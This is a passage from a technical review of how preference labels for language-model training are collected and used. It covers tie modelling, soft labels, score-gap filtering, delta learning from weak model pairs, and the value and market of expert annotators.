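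Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. According to Meta's paper, the company trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with more similar answers. In 2022, Anthropic had also left out the comparisons with the weakest ratings. Neither company reported what the dropped pairs would have added.

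Using the same margin for every pair can be risky. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, tested simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO that scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on pairs with small or large gaps and used GPT-4 to evaluate the results:

| Training pairs | Win rate, margin of 6 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 1 |
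|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps, β = 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps, β = 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

The rows also differed in β, which weakens Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the best margin depends on the gaps in the data. To reach a margin of 6, the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token must differ by 3 when β is 2, but by only 0.6 when β is 10. A difference of 3 makes each token of the chosen answer about 20 times as probable, on average, as each token of the rejected one. That requirement is extreme and could explain the collapse to 3.2%, whatever the gaps in the data.

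### Letting raters call a tie

A forced choice hides the fact that a rater saw no winner. In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proposed using their version for language models. If *g* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B:

P(A preferred) = σ(g − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−g − log θ)

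P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The number θ is at least 1, and higher values mean raters call ties more readily. When θ is 1, raters never call a tie, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. When θ is 3, they call a tie 50% of the time if the answers are equally good and 25% of the time if the gap is 2.

The first line has the same form as the margin loss, with a margin of log θ. Statistically, the margin reflects that someone who picked A when they could have called a tie has given stronger evidence for A than someone who had to choose.

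If raters behave this way, ignoring ties distorts the gaps that a reward model learns. With θ at 3, the results are:

| True quality gap | Learned gap if raters must choose and guess on ties | Learned gap if developers drop the ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 |

Liu and colleagues derived the shrinkage under forced choice and proved that it never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 here. Dropping ties, as InstructGPT's developers did, has the opposite effect, because it keeps only the labels from occasions when the rater preferred one output.

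Both methods rank the answers correctly, but the size of the gap matters once a policy trains on the scores. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the better answer's odds by about 7, while a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. Dropping ties could therefore make a policy favour one of two similar answers far more strongly than the raters' choices justify.

Modelling the ties avoids both distortions. When θ is 3 and the answers are almost equal, a label with a tie option also carries twice the Fisher information of a forced choice, because random guesses are no longer mixed in with real preferences.

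The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to label ties in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553. People may call ties much more often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they did so in 18% of judgments.

The team then trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using one language model to label ties and the other to judge the policies. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was clear when every pair was tied. The all-tied test strongly favours the tie model, because ordinary DPO had labels only on pairs that a language model considered equal.

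For data without a tie option, Liu and colleagues proposed correcting the shrinkage during training. With θ at 5, this raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. A larger policy trained this way beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons with one language model as judge and 54% with another. The researchers chose θ by its accuracy on the test set, which may have inflated the small model's gain.

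The correction also assumes that people guess at random when they see a tie. If they choose the longer answer instead, the correction will amplify the length bias along with the real differences. A tie label also doesn't show that the answers are equally good. A rater who misses the false step in a proof may call it a tie with a correct proof, and the reward model will learn to score them equally.

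### Several labels per pair

If several people judge a pair, developers can train on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of the majority's choice. This share is called a soft label. If a share *q* of raters prefers A, the loss is:

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when A leads by log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.2 points for a share of 55%. Training on every rater's label separately gives the same average loss, so developers can get the benefit by not reducing the labels to a majority vote.

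The next table shows how the loss changes as a reward model raises A's score above B's:

| Record for the pair | Loss with equal scores | A leads by 2 | A leads by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for A | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| One label for A, margin of 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 55% of raters chose A | 0.69 | 1.03 | 2.26 |
| Tie, θ = 3 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 4.04 |

Unlike a single label, a tie label or a soft label near one half penalises a reward model for scoring one output far above the other. This fits the results in *Diverging Preferences*, where reward models trained on every annotator's label were less decisive about tied pairs than those trained on majority votes.

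Soft labels suit differences in taste because they keep the minority's view in the data. They are less reliable when only a few people judge each pair. At a gap of 0.2, four raters will be unanimous about 13% of the time, which makes the soft label identical to an ordinary one.

Repeated labeling is an expensive way to find the better answer in a very close pair, because a majority vote at a gap of 0.2 needs hundreds of labels to be reliable.

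Averaging repeated scores from a language model doesn't necessarily help either. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used Llama 3.1 70B to score answers from 0 to 9. Policies trained on one score per answer, generated without randomness, did 1.9 points better across several benchmarks than policies trained on the average of five randomly sampled scores. The researchers attribute this to noise from random sampling, although averaging should reduce such noise. The difference may instead arise because averages rarely tie exactly, so tiny differences between them become preference labels.

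Soft labels also help explain why some methods drop close pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studied direct Nash optimization, which repeatedly trains a policy on comparisons of its own new answers. The exact version uses soft labels. The practical version keeps only pairs with a large difference in ratings, where the soft label should be close to 1, so an ordinary label can replace it. This filter exists mainly to simplify the loss, not because close pairs have no value.

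### Choosing pairs by their scores

Recent experiments have tested which preference pairs produce the best policies. They mostly use DPO and score the answers with a language model or reward model. Their results seem to conflict on how much the score gap between the two answers matters.

The strongest case against close pairs comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. For each prompt, they sampled 200 answers from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings for each of four starting models, making 84 policies in all.

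The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a language model compares each policy's answer with a reference answer. The main measure was the win rate after a statistical adjustment for length. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%.

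Both answers in the last pairing are good, since the rejected one scores higher than about 84% of the policy's answers. DPO trains the policy to make that rejected answer less likely, which might explain part of the loss in performance. Even so, no pairing made a policy worse than its starting model.

He and colleagues found a smaller penalty for close pairs and a larger one for pairs with very wide gaps. They scored answers from the policy and from a pool of other models, then trained policies on similar amounts of data with different score gaps. Policies trained on gaps of 2 or 3 points on the ten-point scale did best, averaging 1.3 points higher across the benchmarks than those trained on gaps of 1 and 5.4 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more.

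The quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the size of the gap. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. When He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points and better chosen answers raised it by another 1.36.

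*What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this more directly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to build training sets that separated the quality of the chosen answers from the gap, then measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| What improved | What stayed the same | Rise in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen answers | Gap, approximately | 7.1 to 8.7 |
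| Gap | Quality of the chosen answers, approximately | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Gap | The exact chosen answers | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The last row best tests the effect of the gap, because in the second row the sets with wider gaps also had somewhat better chosen answers. In another experiment, the researchers ranked five answers to each prompt. Training on pairs of the best and second-best answers gave a win rate of 33.6%, compared with 36.5% for pairs of the best and worst. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%, so the closer pairs produced most of the improvement that the wider pairs did.

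The gap also seemed to matter little in Tsai and colleagues' experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with minimum rating gaps from 1 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the length-adjusted win rate varied by at most 2.4 points. But the results don't show that the gap itself is unimportant. A higher threshold also changed the number and mix of training pairs, so the harm from having fewer pairs could have offset the benefit of cleaner labels. The researchers also ran each setting only once and capped each round at 2,000 training steps.

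### Why the results differ

The sharpest conflict is between Xiao's and Pan's experiments. With the same chosen answers, moving the rejected answers closer to them lowered performance by 13.5 points in Xiao's experiments and by about 1 to 3 points in Pan's.

One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues took the chosen answers from many models, so the policy could learn from answers better than those it usually wrote. They proved that when the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO approximately reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. When they tested this, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 35.8%. Most of the benefit came from the chosen answers, and the rejected ones added little.

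Xiao and colleagues sampled both answers from the policy itself. Imitating the policy's better answers can still help, but the comparison probably matters more when neither answer comes from a stronger model. So their result may be the better guide for developers who sample both answers from one good policy.

The studies also define "close" differently. In Pan and colleagues' small-gap pairs, the two answers differed by an average of 1.3 to 1.9 points on their reward model's scale. If that scale matches the Bradley-Terry model, raters would still pick the better answer about 79% to 87% of the time. These pairs are closer than the others in the experiment, but they aren't near-ties.

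A more basic problem is that a small gap in a model's scores may mean the label is wrong. Suppose true quality gaps and the model's errors in measuring them both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model then ranks two answers in the wrong order 44% of the time when it scores them 0.2 apart, but 8% of the time when it scores them 2 apart. Pairs with small score gaps could therefore train a policy badly even if many of them have large quality differences that a person would see at once. In that case, correcting the labels would be more useful than dropping the pairs.

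This also helps reconcile Xiao's result with *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, which found that pairs with small predicted gaps worked best. That study took its labels from a separate reward model, so a pair could have a small gap under the policy and still get a clear label. Xiao's team used one reward model both to measure the gap and to choose the winner, so a small gap always meant a doubtful label.

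These experiments are good evidence for avoiding pairs whose automatic scores are close when the same scorer also supplies the label. They are much weaker evidence for discarding pairs in which a careful human called one output "slightly better", because none of them selected pairs by human uncertainty.

### What filtering removes

A filter that keeps only pairs with a clear quality gap removes a far larger share of comparisons between excellent answers than between ordinary ones. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps only pairs whose quality differs by more than 1. The filter keeps 48% of random pairs, but only about 9% of pairs in which both answers are in the policy's top tenth.

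The remaining data contains few examples of how to rank the best answers, and according to *Chasing the Tail*, errors matter most there. As the policy improves, it will also produce fewer pairs with a clear gap, so the same threshold will discard a growing share of new labels.

Discarding labels loses little if they reflect only chance or a surface cue. But some weak preferences contain usable information. Llama 2's reward models predicted "slightly better" choices well above chance, yet Llama 3's filter would exclude such pairs.

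The results of He and colleagues also suggest that small differences between answers can be useful. Their policies learned most from prompts on which different models' answers received similar scores. This is consistent with their preference for moderate gaps, because a prompt with generally similar answers can still supply a pair 2 points apart. Developers can therefore look for clearer comparisons among good answers instead of relying on pairs in which one answer is bad.

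## Building pairs with a known quality difference

Developers can also create clear comparisons by taking the chosen answer from a better model and the rejected one from a worse model, so nobody has to judge the pair. Earlier tests show which model is better on average, but the quality gap in any single pair is unknown.

Labeling the better model's answer as preferred can help when raters can't see the errors. Suppose the better model gets 70% of hard proofs right, the worse one gets 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When exactly one proof in a pair is right, this label is correct 70% of the time, while raters who couldn't find the errors would do no better than chance. If the two answers are equally good, or differ only in taste, the label only records which model wrote which answer.

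### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that such pairs can improve a policy even if the chosen answers are no better than its own. They write μ(x, y) for the utility of answer y to prompt x, which may be human preference or any other measure. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected), that meet two conditions:

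- The chosen answer's utility is no higher than the policy's current capability, so supervised fine-tuning on it hurts the policy or at best doesn't help.
- Preference training on the pair improves the policy beyond the utility of the chosen answer.

The delta is the difference in utility. The hypothesis says only that such pairs exist, so it allows for pairs that don't help.

In a controlled test, the researchers defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include some. The researchers had the same model write answers with exact numbers of headings, then trained it on them:

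| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 headings | none used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the policy to imitate answers with three headings moved it towards writing three. When it was trained to prefer three headings to two, it learned to write more headings, and the data gave no upper limit. In one example, it put almost every word in bold.

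In the last row, both answers had three headings, so the labels carried no information about headings, and the number hardly changed. This fits the idea that chance labels cancel out over many pairs. But Geng and colleagues counted only headings here, so the test wouldn't have revealed other effects of arbitrary labels.

They then tested a difference in general quality by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 62.7 when they instead fine-tuned the model on its own answers, and to 63.2 when they reversed the preference. The gain is small, but the drop after reversal suggests that the direction of the preference mattered.

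### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues developed their method mainly because strong supervision was expensive and scarce, not to address near-ties. They compared it with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Tülu 3's developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts, and many of the answers came from much larger models. They had GPT-4o score the answers, which cost about $10,000, and paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.

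Geng's team kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took each pair from two small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

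Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 45.8, yet training the starting model to prefer its answers to an even weaker model's helped. The best pair beat the Tülu 3 data by 0.4 points, but that lead means little, partly because the researchers reported the best of five random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers had also done. Matching Tülu 3's recipe without a judge is still impressive.

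The labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of pairs. A policy trained on the pairs after GPT-4o relabelled them averaged 62.9, so paying for GPT-4o's labels brought no overall benefit.

A model that is better on average can still be worse in important ways. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into giving unsafe answers, and training on this pair lowered the policy's average safety score from 93.2 to 85.5. The Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 87.3, so the pair probably caused only part of the drop.

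Geng and colleagues also trained policies on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped little once they were about as good as the policy's own.

Geng's result conflicts with that of Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. Pan's team used win rates on chat prompts, while Geng's team averaged scores across many benchmarks and compared only the best dataset for each source of chosen answers.

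### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues proved that this can work in a simple setting, logistic regression. Each example x is a list of *d* random numbers, and its true label is 1 if θ\*·x is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where θ\* is the correct list of weights. A student and two weaker teachers apply the same rule with their own weights, θ₀, θ_c and θ_r. A model's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and θ\*.

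For each example, the chosen label *y_c* comes from the better teacher and the rejected label *y_r* from the worse one. Training raises the log-probability of *y_c* and lowers that of *y_r*:

step for one example ∝ (y_c − y_r) x

average step ∝ θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

If the teachers give the same label, the step is zero. On average, the student moves towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The component of this movement towards θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

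The teachers' errors also push the student sideways. Training initially helps if the progress outweighs this push:

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs satisfy the condition once *d* exceeds 2,000.

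The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the errors in this example are at right angles, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. With unlimited training, the student would end up following the difference between the teachers, which gives the right label only 57% of the time. The theorem therefore explains how weak teachers can improve a student, but not why the policy in the Tülu 3 experiment gained six points.

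The theorem also predicts smaller gains for stronger students. The factor 1 − α₀² is 0.35 when the student is 80% accurate but only 0.001 when it is 99% accurate.

### Olmo 3 and reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used this approach for its open models. The developers first fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on reasoning traces written by other models. Further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made it worse. But training it on pairs, with those same traces as the chosen answers and traces from a much weaker model as the rejected ones, improved it.

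The developers report gains from each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on these pairs, and reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check. They also credit the DPO stage with preparing the model for reinforcement learning. Because the chosen traces came from a stronger model, the results don't show whether weak answers are enough. But the results suggest that an answer no longer useful to imitate can still be useful in a comparison.

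In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested weaker reasoning traces by training Nemotron, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training it to imitate traces from a weaker 7B model lowered its maths scores. Training it to prefer those traces to a 3B model's raised its maths scores by about as much as training on correct and incorrect traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Taking the preferred traces from better models made little further difference in maths, but science and coding scores kept rising.

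Another of their experiments makes the role of the quality gap less clear. The researchers sampled pairs from a single 4B model and sorted them by whether the final answers were right. Training raised Nemotron's maths score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% however they arranged the pairs, even when both answers were right or when only the rejected answer was right.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But traces that reach a wrong answer probably also contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer them should have lowered performance. Some of the gain may come from preference training itself, regardless of the labels. Training on Geng's reversed pairs did lower performance, so the evidence is mixed.

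### When the gap is one of style

A policy can learn to tell two models apart without learning why one is better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using prompts from the preference data for Olmo 2 1B. In the original data, a language model ranked answers from many models. The researchers replaced those answers with answers from one larger and one smaller model of the same family, and repeated this with five such pairs.

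They also built a dataset from nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores. Each pair took its chosen answer from a higher tier than its rejected one, and no judge ranked individual answers. The table gives the change in each policy's average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Policy | Original data | One pair of models, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
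|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

On four benchmarks, training Olmo 2 1B on the original data raised its score by 4.80 points, while training it on the single pairs lowered its score by an average of 0.14 points.

Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style. If the chosen model uses some feature in a share *p_c* of its answers and the rejected model uses it in a share *p_r*, a classifier that sees only this feature can predict the label with the following accuracy:

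accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. This label bias can arise without any human rater.

In practice, chosen and rejected answers differed a lot in style. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. On school maths problems, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and bullet points, ranked chosen answers above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. During training, policies learned to separate chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, but this brought little or no benefit on benchmarks. The bold-heading experiment shows how much DPO can amplify even a small, consistent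 difference in style.

Using nine models helped three of the four policies, probably because the middle-tier models supplied chosen answers in some pairs and rejected answers in others, so their style no longer predicted the label. The gains remained well below those from the original data, except for Mistral, which gained little from any dataset. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of style, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

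They also did not rerun Geng's best pair, which used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. Geng's team had found that training the larger Olmo 2 7B on this pair matched training it on the original preference data, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so training did not generally reward longer answers. Single pairs can evidently work well, but they do not do so reliably.

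*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that results depend on the pair. Training on each of three pairs' datasets separately raised Qwen3 8B's average on reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. Training on all three datasets together gave 74.9, about the average of the separate results. Training a small set of additional weights on each dataset and merging the three sets gave 79.3. The merged weights may combine different strengths, but the researchers can't yet predict which pairs will combine well.

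Using two search models from the ZeroSearch family lowered Qwen3 8B's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models had learned different skills, so the larger one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller.

The size-based labels were also checked against reference answers. In the reasoning data, when exactly one answer in a pair was right, the larger model had written it only about two-thirds of the time. So even when one model is known to be better on average, many individual labels can be wrong.

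### Two excellent answers

Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairings of models, and only two made the policy worse than its starting point. Both used strong models, with Qwen 2.5 72B's answers preferred to those of the 32B or 14B model. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. The researchers suggest that because both were much better than the policy's own answers, the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour. Xiao and colleagues' policies also did worse when the rejected answer was one of the policy's better ones.

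A developer whose policy is already the best model available can still pair its answers with a weaker model's. Geng's team did this with the two Llama models and gained 0.4 points. These pairs can teach the policy to avoid a weaker model's mistakes. But the method can't rank two excellent answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt, because it relies on the answers coming from different models, so ranking them still requires a judge who can tell which is better.

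## Expert annotators

It may take a mathematician to rank two excellent long proofs, or a doctor to rank two excellent medical answers. AI developers now spend heavily on such experts, but there is little direct evidence of how much their preference labels improve a reward model.

### How expertise changes a label

One way to include expertise in the Bradley-Terry model is to multiply the quality gap by the rater's sensitivity, *k*:

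P(rater picks the better answer) = σ(k × quality gap)

The true gap multiplied by a rater's *k* is the effective gap, or how large the difference looks to that rater. Suppose two proofs have a true gap of 2 because one has a false step near the end. A rater who can barely follow them has a *k* of 0.1, so the effective gap is 0.2 and the rater picks the better proof 55% of the time. A mathematician with a *k* of 1 picks it 88% of the time.

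The Fisher information one label gives about the true gap is k² p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 for the ordinary rater and 0.105 for the mathematician. On this pair, one label from the mathematician is therefore as informative as about 42 from ordinary raters, and it is good value if it costs up to 42 times as much.

That assumes the ordinary raters' mistakes are random. If they share a bias towards longer answers and the faulty proof is longer, buying more of their labels can make a majority vote less accurate. Mathematicians with the same bias would still usually pick the better proof.

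Expertise doesn't help with true ties, because no value of *k* changes a gap of zero. It also doesn't help with differences in taste. *TIGER* (2026), a method for generating research ideas, accounts for these differences by training a separate reward model for each researcher. In a test with language models as the raters, reward models predicted a rater's rankings 8 to 9 percentage points better when trained on that rater's scores than when trained on another rater's.

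### How often professionals agree

Some of the best figures on expert comparisons come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked people in the relevant occupation to compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels to show which was which. The 220 tasks in this part of the test covered 44 occupations, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. A grade *H* was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

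agreement between two graders = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If there were no ties and every pair had the same quality gap, that gap would be about 1.5. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about as often, at 72.6%, on much simpler tasks. Expertise may still have made a difference, because ordinary raters, whom OpenAI didn't test, might have agreed far less on the professional tasks.

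Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. The average therefore probably overstates how well experts agree on the strongest outputs. Still, it is possible that few of those comparisons were near-ties. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time, but it could have clearly won some tasks and clearly lost others.

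OpenAI also gave other experts a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human. In 23% of their ratings, the experts thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in most of the rest. Graders often considered style and visual appeal as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement was probably about taste.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for medical conversations, has more data but involves an easier task. Physicians judge whether a single answer meets a stated criterion, such as advising emergency care, instead of choosing between two answers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The judgments covered 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the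 cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, presumably using a different measure.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern results from how they measured an answer's quality, which was by how many physicians passed it. A weaker version remained after they reduced the overlap between the measures of quality and agreement. But physicians' agreement that two good answers both meet a criterion doesn't show which answer is better.

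The researchers also found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. In some of these cases, a fuller description of the patient might help more than a more specialised doctor, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Judging a case within one's own specialty had no detectable effect either, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

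### Specialists in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA used specialists to collect actual preference labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each with three to five annotators and different entry requirements for each kind of task. The agreement measure here is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most:

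| Task | Extra requirement for annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 0.857 |

These figures look far better than GDPval's, but NVIDIA calculated them after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, it kept only the three labels that agreed most, then dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. If five annotators flipped coins between "A is better" and "B is better", at least three would always match, so the labels kept would agree perfectly.

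The specialists' scores are no higher than the generalists', but the specialists judged different and probably harder questions, so we can't tell from the table what their expertise added. The answers in each pair also came from two different models, out of 17 of very different sizes, so many of the gaps between paired answers were probably larger than those between two samples from one good policy.

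Preference strength may be an unreliable way to find near-ties, because it varied by contractor in this dataset. Annotators from Scale AI mostly called the chosen answer "better", while those from Translated were much more likely to call it "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the models. NVIDIA excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward-model training.

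### Whether expert labels make better reward models

In a direct test, experts and ordinary raters would label the same pairs, and researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels and check both models on answers with known errors. No such study appears to have been published. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that MultiPref records annotators' expertise, so the data for a first attempt may already exist. *ResponseRank* used MultiPref to study preference strength instead.

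Indirect evidence mildly supports using expert annotators. NVIDIA's reward models beat the previous best results on two benchmarks by about 10 percentage points, but their training dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, and nearly half of the labels came from generalists.

*REALM* (2026) tested a method that estimates each annotator's skill while training a model on their labels. The method improved accuracy by up to 7.7 points on three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality. It made almost no difference on a fourth, whose trained annotators were about equally good. This fits the idea that knowing who gave a label is useful when some annotators notice more than others, but the annotators were classifying text rather than comparing answers.

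Another argument for using experts is that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). The paper adds that people with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

### The market for expertise

In September 2025, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 members of its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. The Decoder reported that this was about a third of the team and that staff had to take skills tests shortly before the layoffs. xAI told staff by email that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. It also announced that it would expand its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance tenfold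 because they were "adding huge value", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

Companies that supply experts to AI developers have grown quickly. Mercor, one of the largest, was billing at a rate of $2 billion a year by July 2026, double the rate four months earlier. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reported that 60% to 70% of this went to its contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic were customers, and Meta had suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

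Its competitors have grown too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported that Micro1's annual billings rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months and that Handshake's had passed $1 billion. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reported that Snorkel's annual revenue rate rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. It also described strong revenue growth at Surge AI but gave no figures.

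This is good evidence that developers value expertise, but weak evidence that they sought it because outputs were nearly tied. The only reason xAI gave was the value that specialists added. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, said developers wanted harder data for more capable systems. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, a claim that also suits his investors. NVIDIA's researchers came closest to the problem of unresolved comparisons when they said that effective feedback on difficult tasks requires deep expertise, but that is a reason to hire people who can see real differences and doesn't suggest that the differences had become small.

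The revenue figures don't separate preference labels from other work either. Much of what these companies sell is now something else.

### From choosing answers to writing problems

Lambert writes that, besides preference labels, human data work now focuses mainly on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. At Snorkel, experts devise scenarios, tasks and grading criteria, while AI handles much of the quality control.

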